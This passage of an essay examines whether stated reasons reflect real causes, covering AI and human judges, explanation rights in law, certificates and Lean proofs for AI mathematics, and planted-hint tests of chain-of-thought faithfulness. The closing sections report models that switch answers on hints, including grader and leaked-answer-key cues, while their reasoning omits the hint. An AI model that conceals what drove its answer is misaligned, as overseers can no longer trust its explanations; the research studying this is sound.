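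Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, repeated Klerman and Spamann's car accident case with GPT-5. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a detailed account in the French trade press, describes the design. The accident happened in one state and both parties lived in the other, and the court had to decide which state's law applied. A Wyoming court uses a rule that selects the law of the place of the accident. A South Dakota court uses a looser standard, which the researchers took to select the law of the parties' home state. The correct answers were therefore:

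| | Accident in Kansas, parties from Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, parties from Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| **Court in Wyoming** | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| **Court in South Dakota** | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 chose the correct law in every case, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79%, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50%. A model could score 50% by always applying the law of the place of the accident. Half of its opinions would reach the correct result and give the correct legal ground for it, even though its choice of law did not depend on which court was hearing the case.

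GPT-5 can't have used that shortcut, because it passed a counterfactual test in which its answers changed with both the court and the place of the accident. GPT-4o likewise changed its decision when the precedent changed. If these factors appear in either model's opinion, they did affect its decision, but we can't say the same of the reasons most of the judges gave.

The results don't establish that the rest of the opinion is accurate. Suppose GPT-4o writes that the precedent controls because both defendants gave the perpetrators the same kind of assistance. It may have responded only to which side won the earlier case. To find out, researchers would have to keep the earlier outcome and change the kind of assistance so that the precedent no longer applied. If the model still followed the precedent and confidently claimed that the cases were similar, its explanation would not describe how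 it decided. Researchers have since used the same basic design on language models by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it.

A model that shows no bias towards sympathetic parties may still have other biases, such as the effect of religion that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a simulated-jury experiment in which GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and less ready to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors held on to early impressions and based decisions on ideology or affinity with the defendant. However, the researchers had given those jurors personal profiles, so some of the affinity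 may come from playing the assigned roles.

Klerman and Spamann published their experiment in 2022, so GPT-5's training data may include descriptions of it, which could also affect the results. "Correct" also has a narrow meaning in these studies. A judge who departs from the obvious reading of a flexible standard may be using the discretion it gives her. Posner and Saran treat such departures as an essential part of judging, and they doubt that many cases call for strict application of rules.

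Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested the formalism more broadly. Their six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking them to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, slightly more success than Posner and Saran had with GPT-4o, but they remained far more rigid than people.

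So the reasoning and the decisions both leave out the same thing. This is a modest form of faithfulness that the human judges in the war crimes experiment lacked. The finding that requiring reasons barely changes the models' answers is harder to interpret. The models may add reasons to an answer they have already reached, or they may go through much the same considerations whether or not anyone asks for reasons, in which case the written reasons could be quite accurate. A test that only compares answers with and without reasons cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

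In an April 2026 lecture, summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said of the models that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions." He also described what he called the paradox of the official story. Developers train models on judicial opinions, which present decisions as following from the law and leave out much of what moved the judges. A model that imitates these opinions could therefore follow the law more closely than the judges did, because it learns to decide cases the way the opinions say judges decide them. It could equally learn to write the official story regardless of what produced its answer.

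### When law demands the actual reason

Courts do not always care whether a stated reason was the real one. The landlord who appeals because page 40 of the file does contain an inventory is right that the judge's reason was wrong. But if the landlord also missed the legal deadline for making a claim on the deposit, and nobody disputes the dates, the appeal court can uphold the ruling on that ground, even if the trial judge never thought of it. This is a settled rule for appeals from lower courts in the United States, provided the facts already in the record support the new ground.

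American courts are even more generous to legislatures when they review ordinary economic laws. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court said that such a law survives if anyone can conceive of a rational basis for it, whether or not that basis motivated the legislators. The standard is much stricter for laws that treat men and women differently. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), a case about a men-only military college, the Court required a genuine justification and rejected one that the state had invented for the lawsuit.

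An administrative agency must defend a decision in court on the grounds it gave when making it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the company was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company. It based the refusal on what it took to be established court-made rules about people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that the earlier cases did not support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers also cited its expertise and statutory powers, but the Court would not uphold the refusal on grounds that the Commission itself had not adopted.

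Courts and agencies are treated differently because an appeal court can decide a question of law for itself, and so can replace the trial judge's reason with its own. In *Chenery*, Congress had entrusted the choice to the Commission, so the Court would have been making the Commission's decision if it had supplied a policy reason. The Commission reconsidered, ruled against the managers again with better reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

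A similar division is useful for AI outputs. A payslip can show whether a loan applicant earns enough, regardless of why the system gave its answer. But when an organisation gives a system discretion, for example to choose which of several qualified applicants gets a flat, no document can settle who should get it. A good argument written afterwards shows only that somebody could have made the choice for that reason.

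Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's decision by its stated reasons, which may not be its real ones. Courts are generally reluctant to question officials about their thoughts, but they made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question from early in his term and that his staff had looked for a department that would request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise," and the Court sent the decision back.

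The Court also found that the evidence before the Secretary could reasonably have supported his choice, so a reader who had only his memorandum would have had little ground to reject it. The emails and the sequence of events showed that his stated reason was not his actual one. Roberts limited the ruling to serious mismatches between stated and actual reasons, noting that courts may not set aside a decision merely because an official also had unstated motives.

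In jury selection, courts look for hidden motives by comparing decisions. American lawyers can remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. Suppose a prosecutor says he removed a Black woman because her brother has a criminal conviction, but he kept a white woman whose brother also has one. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court treated such comparisons as evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. A court can make the comparison without knowing what the prosecutor was thinking, but like a checker of the loan letters, it has to see more than one decision.

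### Notices about automated decisions

People subject to automated decisions rarely see internal emails or other people's files, so legislators have given them rights to an explanation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk.

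The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The word "actually" makes this a right to a causal explanation, so a company cannot satisfy it with a sensible account of why someone might doubt her ability to pay. The Court also held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It suggested that the company might satisfy the requirement by telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that disclosure would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which balances the interests.

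A statement that reports the result of a counterfactual test can be both short and true, as in "With two more years at your current address you would have passed." It is less informative when factors interact. If the two years would help only someone who also has a permanent job, the company has to say so, and with many such conditions the statement becomes long.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation using the system for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person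 considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already provide the right.

The wording of Article 86 of the EU AI Act is less demanding than the Court's reading of the GDPR. "Main elements of the decision" could mean the factors that led the system to its output or the grounds on which the organisation now defends the result. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For the kinds of use Article 86 covers, those duties now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties but depends on the same category of systems, so it is uncertain how much anyone can do with it before then.

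Since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, US lenders have had to give refused applicants the specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards.

Even a lender who names only factors that it actually considered, as the CFPB's commentary requires, needs a method for picking the principal reasons from a score. The commentary accepts several methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. Take an applicant who gets 20 points for income and 10 for length of employment:

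| | Applicant | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income** | 20 | 28 | 8 | 40 | 20 |
| **Length of employment** | 10 | 22 | 12 | 25 | 15 |

With these invented figures, her employment is the top reason under the first method and her income is the top reason under the second. Both reasons are real in the sense that more points on either factor would have raised her score. But the order depends on whom the lender compares her with, and the lender doesn't have to disclose that in the notice. A lender legally required to give the actual reason therefore still has some choice about which reason to give, and it has more choice when a model combines hundreds of factors that affect one another.

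### Justifiable or explainable AI

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks lawmakers who create a right to an explanation risk asking for the wrong thing. In *Explanation and justification*, she argues that computer scientists developed "explainable AI" for people who build or use a system, while the right belongs to the person affected by a decision. That person wants to know whether the decision was fair and followed the rules of her community, and has little interest in the mathematics. Hadfield therefore calls for "justifiable AI" instead.

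An accurate explanation of a program's output used to be more likely to give reasons that a person could assess. Hadfield recalls MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. Experts had written its rules, so when a doctor asked for an explanation, the program could display the rules it had applied, and the doctor could reject the advice if a crucial step seemed medically unsound. Modern systems find their own patterns in data, and an accurate description of those patterns may contain nothing that a doctor would recognise as a medical reason.

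Her main example is again a refused loan. She considers "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" a valid justification, because the rules of the market let lenders refuse on that basis. It would be invalid to refuse applicants because of their race, because they did not bribe the loan officer, or because the officer had bet the applications in a poker game and lost. A brain scan of the officer might show that a certain region of the brain helped cause the refusal. That would be a true causal claim, but it would be neither a good nor a bad reason for refusing a loan.

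Hadfield wants procedures for challenging justifications, like the professional reviews, complaints bodies and malpractice suits that medicine already has. She and colleagues have explored a licence that would let an organisation deploy an automated system only if human managers could adequately justify its decisions. She leaves open whether such a system would have to be explainable in the sense computer scientists use. She wrote the essay about Canada's Bill C-11, which would have created a right to an explanation without defining "explanation". The bill lapsed in 2021, and its successor, Bill C-27, lapsed in January 2025.

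The scanner example is persuasive against causal explanations given at a level where no rule applies, but it does not show that causes are irrelevant. The officer who lost at poker could also send the letter about profitability, and his refusal is invalid only because of how he reached it. Hadfield accepts that causes matter when she writes that people want to know the decision "did not turn on illegitimate factors, and was not random." Showing this requires a counterfactual test or other evidence about the cause.

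Volokh doesn't require a true account of how an AI judge reached its decision, because he judges its opinion by whether it persuades competent readers. Hadfield can't dispense with such an account, since her standard includes rules about how lenders may decide. Her proposal is best understood as giving applicants only the causes of a decision that a rule makes relevant.

Critics can still object that the filter removes too much. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand how an institution makes decisions so that they can plan their lives around its rules and hold it accountable when it makes mistakes. An applicant who learns only that lending to her was unprofitable can do neither. That explanation would probably not satisfy US credit law either, since it is about as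 vague as saying she failed to meet the lender's internal standards.

Suppose the system counted the applicant's recent change of address against her. No rule forbids this, so under Hadfield's standard the lender would not have to tell her. If she knew, she could explain that she had moved to care for a parent, for example, or wait six months before applying again. If enough applicants learned that moving house counts against them, they could argue that the law should forbid it. Nobody can make that argument while lenders disclose only the causes that existing rules make relevant.

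## Justifications that can be checked without trusting their author

If an AI system says that 8,633 is not prime because 89 × 97 = 8,633, the user can do the multiplication and be certain, even if the system guessed or its developer is dishonest. The user doesn't need to know what caused the system to give that answer, whereas a refused loan applicant has good reason to ask what caused the decision.

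Suppose an AI system tells a user that 8,633 is 89 times 97. The two factors are a certificate, a piece of evidence that comes with an answer and lets a simple procedure confirm it. She can check them with one multiplication. Without them, she would have to try dividing 8,633 by the primes up to its square root, about 93, and would reach 89 only on the 24th and last try. If the system offers no factors for some other number, she learns little, because that number may be prime or the system may have searched badly.

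### Proving that an answer is the best possible

It is less obvious how a system could prove that nobody can improve on its answer. Suppose a housing association asks a program to place as many of five applicants as possible in five flats, with one person to a flat. Each applicant can use only some of the flats:

| Applicant | Suitable flats |
|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 |
| Ben | 1, 2 |
| Cleo | 2 |
| Dev | 2, 3, 4 |
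| Eva | 3, 5 |

The program puts Ana in flat 1, Ben in flat 2, Dev in flat 4 and Eva in flat 3, which leaves Cleo without a flat. To show that no allocation could house all five, the program adds a list: flat 1, flat 2, Dev, Eva. Anyone can check in the table that every suitable pairing involves at least one item on this list. An allocation can use each item only once, so it can't contain more than four pairings. Cleo's lawyer can confirm this without seeing the program's code.

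Computer scientists call a set of pairs like this a matching and the list a cover. A program that supplies such evidence with every answer is a certifying algorithm.

The problem is harder when the pairs don't come from two separate groups. If three people are each willing to share a room with either of the others, only one pair can form, but a cover like the one above would need two people. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a more general certificate, the odd-set cover. It gives each person a whole number as a label. For every possible pair, either one of the two people has label 1, or both have the same label of 2 or more. If n₁ people have label 1, n₂ have label 2, and so on, then:

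number of pairs ≤ n₁ + ⌊n₂/2⌋ + ⌊n₃/2⌋ + …

A person with label 1 can belong to only one pair, and a group of n people can form at most ⌊n/2⌋ pairs among themselves, where the brackets mean rounding down. If all three room-sharers have label 2, the bound is ⌊3/2⌋ = 1, which is the right answer.

The software library LEDA returns such labels together with the matching. *Linear-Time Algorithms for Maximum-Weight Induced Matchings and Minimum Chain Covers* (2017) provides a similar certificate for a special kind of matching, and notes that users can then confirm each result without trusting the algorithm or its code. They still have to trust the checking program, but it is usually much simpler. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) also calls for a formal proof that the checking program is correct.

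A check is sound if it rejects every wrong answer, whatever evidence comes with it, or accepts one only with a small known probability. It is complete if every correct answer has evidence that the check accepts. For matchings, the counting argument above proves soundness. Proving completeness is much harder because it requires showing that suitable labels always exist, but the user doesn't need to check that proof. If such labels didn't always exist, the program would sometimes fail to find them for a correct answer, but the user would still never accept a wrong one.

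If a check never accepts a wrong answer, even a model that is right once in a thousand attempts is useful to anyone willing to run it until an answer passes.

### Interactive proofs

Some claims have no known short certificate. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one produces the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points, six lines and two lines at every point, but a drawing shows that they are not isomorphic. For graphs with thousands of points, computer scientists know of no short proof of non-isomorphism that works in every case.

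A person can still test a system that claims to know that two graphs are not isomorphic:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. She renames its points at random and shows the system the result.
3. The system says which graph she started from.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful system can always tell which one was scrambled. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled copy contains no information about the coin toss, so the system can only guess and is right half the time. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

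Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025). *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) defines the prover, who makes the claim, as having unlimited computing power, while the verifier has to finish in a reasonable time. Soundness has to hold against every prover, including one that knows the procedure and tries to cheat. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) quantifies both the completeness error, which is the chance of rejecting a true claim, and the soundness error, which is the chance of accepting a false one. In the graph test, the completeness error is zero and the soundness error is one half per round.

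Random checks can save a verifier from reading a long proof. *State of the Art Report* (2023) describes a theorem that a prover can write proofs for a large class of claims in a special format. The verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits of the proof and catches a false claim at least half the time. Repeating the check 20 times reduces the chance of missing a false claim to at most about one in a million.

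Passing 20 rounds is very strong evidence for a claim, enough to turn initial odds of 1,000 to 1 against it into odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. But the risk of accepting a false claim grows if the system can try again with other claims. If it makes a million false claims and publishes whichever ones pass, it has about a 61% chance of getting at least one through. The verifier can guard against this with little extra work, since another 20 rounds reduce each false claim's chance of passing to about one in a trillion.

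A transcript of the graph test is much weaker evidence for people who were not there, because they have to trust that the coin tosses were random and secret. A dishonest verifier could have told the system the answers. With a factorisation or a cover, every reader can check the result directly.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, applied this theory to machine learning. A model's accuracy is normally an average over many inputs, so it guarantees nothing about the particular input that a user cares about. They therefore trained models to give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program. Their test problem was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and a model can prove it by supplying the numbers −1 and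 3:

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

The equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6 can be used to justify the claim that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. The verifier confirms the equation and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6.

Developers can train the model to imitate records of successful proofs, or they can have it attempt its own proofs and reward it when the verifier accepts them. Either way, training can make the model better at proving correct answers, but it can't weaken the verifier's soundness. So developers can safely reward this model for convincing its checker, which is much riskier when the checker is a person, because a bad argument might persuade them.

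Later work gives up some of this certainty to cover more tasks. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) studies verifiers that are neural networks, including language models that judge whether code is correct. A trained verifier may miss errors that a capable prover can find and exploit. Researchers therefore have to measure its soundness, and a good result against current provers may not hold against future ones.

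### Proof assistants

Mathematical proofs can also serve as certificates, but mathematicians usually write them in prose and leave out steps they consider obvious, which readers need expertise and time to fill in. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. In February 2026, OpenAI shared a model's attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

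A proof assistant such as Lean checks the steps of a proof so that a human reader doesn't have to. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The author can use any software to find the steps, including a language model, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of its source. Lean does let authors mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add their own assumptions, so whoever receives a proof has to make sure it contains neither.

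Turning prose proofs into Lean code was slow, skilled work until AI systems changed this in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic announced in early September that a swarm of AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code. The start-up Axiom Math later formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. It says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Human referees had missed these errors but had not accepted a false theorem. Helfgott's proof also passed Lean's check in November.

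The kernel could contain a bug, and a hostile author might attack the checking software instead of proving anything. Both possibilities mattered when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. This conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed had been open since 1859, and he found the proof with help from Claude, the company's AI model. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how members of the Lean community checked its 17 million lines. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also worked on an inert export so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A day after the release, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library,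 Mathlib, certified the result.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contains both machine-checked proofs and proofs that exist only in prose. The company's post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results and came out of an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that one of the proofs, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, stunned leading mathematicians.

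*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. It puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, or about 156 results, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results were published without full verification.

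OpenAI warns that some of the results without a Lean proof could have problems, and promises to correct them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the company describes the manuscripts as raw research data. OpenAI had made a stronger commitment in August, when it took responsibility for the correctness of the ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all of which had Lean proofs. In *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), noze says it is not in a position to judge the mathematics in that release, but it can still discuss how the proofs guarantee that the mathematics is correct.

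Within a day of the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction in the other two that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting or clarifying some claims. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but according to Infobae, Scientific American credits outside experts. Lean would reject a proof with a sign error in one of its steps. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

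Outside checking of the remaining manuscripts has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. By the end of November, the press had reported withdrawals and repairs but hardly any outside confirmations. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays the Financial Times, reports that the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, had still not been checked. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result had already simplified his work, so an error in it could now affect his work too.

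Having another model read the prose does not settle much. A mathematician writing in Information Age (*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, 2026) gave one of the high-profile results to OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol and got back the verdict "a serious hallucination". Either the manuscript or that verdict may be wrong.

The 4,000 attempts make the prose proofs harder to trust. Suppose the model solved 300 problems and failed on 3,700, and OpenAI's screening let through 2% of the failures. The release would then contain 300 right results and 74 wrong ones, so about a fifth would be wrong. These figures are invented, but they show why outsiders need to know about the failures. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve. A valid Lean proof of the intended statement establishes the result no matter how many other attempts failed.

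### When the formal statement is not the intended one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the problem people care about, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Mismatches are easy to overlook. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0 because natural numbers cannot be negative, so a formula copied from a textbook may change its meaning. A statement can also include conditions that nothing satisfies. Lean will accept a proof of any claim about even primes greater than 2, since there are none.

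Such errors are common enough to have a name, "misformalisations", and the Reservoir page for *Formal Conjectures*, a project that collects open problems in Lean, invites contributors to fix them. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in the October release matched the original problems. Until somebody does, even the results with Lean proofs depend on OpenAI's wording of the problems.

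Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof. Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was especially easy because Mathlib had its own version. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version. Users of AI systems could generally ask someone other than the prover to write the statement, preferably before the prover starts work.

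Another OpenAI result required more human judgment. On 26 October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on firm mathematical foundations, which is half of a famous prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The Lean code is about a million lines long. Readers who cannot compare the statement with the problem themselves have to rely on the committee.

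A correct Lean proof can also accompany an incorrect prose proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was right.

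Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the proof OpenAI announced in September for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. At one point the prose paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean code uses five, so the Lean result is weaker. It also relies on a different argument. The researchers say that the Lean code fails to confirm the prose, but they do not claim that the prose is wrong.

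According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If the Lean proof is correct and differs from the paper's, the theorem holds, but a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate is relying on a result that no machine has checked.

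Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate all mathematical prose, because prose can be ambiguous. People can still compare a particular passage with its translation and find the discrepancies, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### Claims without a usable certificate

In the housing example, the cover proves that at least one applicant must go without a flat. It does not show that Cleo should be the one, since the association could have left out Ana or Ben and still housed four people. The proof also depends on the table being accurate. If a clerk forgot to record that Cleo could live in flat 5, the cover would be valid for the table but wrong about the real applicants.

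Many important claims have no formal statement. A program can prove that a prison sentence of 14 months lies between a legal minimum of six and a maximum of 24. To prove that the sentence is fair, somebody would first have to define fairness in terms the program could check, and that definition would decide most of the dispute. A program could also prove that one treatment gives the longest survival according to a particular statistical model. Whether this treatment is best also depends on how well the model fits the patient and how much she minds the side effects. In both examples, the proof answers a narrower question than the one people asked, and a careless reader may trust the rest of the answer because part of it is certain.

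Some precise claims are also difficult to certify. A working school timetable is its own certificate, because anyone can check it for clashes. Showing that no timetable would work can be much harder. For many such problems, nobody knows a general way to write a short proof of impossibility, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Interactive proofs can verify some claims that have no known short certificate, but the theory allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real system has. A school that accepted only certified answers would therefore have to reject some correct ones.

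### Certainty without understanding

Trusting outputs because of their justifications, as proposed, requires reasons that the checker can follow. A program can follow the reasoning in a long Lean proof, but people may understand only the statement it proves. The physicists on the Yang–Mills committee wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the AI's 1,147-page prose proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was "super excited" about the Riemann hypothesis but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge warned that his own account of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense".

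This need not be a problem for someone who only wants to use a theorem. But a mathematician who understands a proof can see which assumptions are necessary and adapt its method to other problems. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, quoted by 72news.ru, says that mathematicians need to know both that something is true and why. Kim said he did not know whether anyone yet understood the proof of the Hodge result that had simplified his work.

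A short certificate can provide both certainty and understanding. From the list of two flats and two people, Cleo's lawyer can see that nobody could have housed all five applicants, because Ana, Ben and Cleo are competing for the same two flats. People may eventually extract similarly clear explanations from the long proofs. Certifying Alpöge's argument took a day. He says he intends to understand it and write it up properly, and Martin Bridson, president of the institute that offers a prize for the Riemann hypothesis, expects that understanding it will take time.

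## Whether a model's stated reasons match what moved its answer

Loan refusals and medical recommendations come with no certificate of correctness, so someone checking them may want to know whether the stated reasons influenced the model's answer. Researchers test this by changing the question, changing the model's written reasoning, or measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers.

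### Planting a hint

The planted-hint test resembles the experiment in which Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and then looked for him in the judges' written reasons. A researcher takes a multiple-choice question and proceeds as follows:

1. She asks the model the question and records its answer.
2. She asks again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
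3. She keeps the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. She checks whether the model's explanation in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose the model answers A at first and C after the remark about the professor. If its explanation defends C on the merits and never mentions the professor, it probably leaves out something that moved the answer. The result of the test is a rate:

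faithfulness rate = switched answers whose explanation admits the hint ÷ all switched answers

Unlike a judge, a model can answer the same question twice without remembering the first time, which lets the researcher look at individual cases.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), their cues included attributing an answer to an authority and arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test, with six types of hint, to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young reports that in this study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned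 the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

### Twelve open models

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Young used six hints, and for each question they all pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint moved that option to the top of the list. The other five were in words, and they made the models switch to the hinted option 10,276 times.

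Claude Sonnet 4 then read the chains of thought and judged whether each one relied on the hint to reach its answer. It found that they did in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size explained almost none of the variation. Young also used another method, which searched the text for telltale words such as "professor" and had three other language models vote on the chains without any. The two methods give quite different results:

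| What the hint says | Switched answers | Admitted, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Admitted, according to word search and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
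| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young relies mainly on Claude's figures and concludes that models are more open about hints that involve breaking rules than about social pressure. One possible reason is that developers trained them to flag ethical problems. But according to both the word search and the vote, models admit to the professor hint more often than any other. The results differ because a chain can mention the professor and then argue for C on other grounds. The word search counts this as an admission, while Claude may classify the argument as not depending on the professor.

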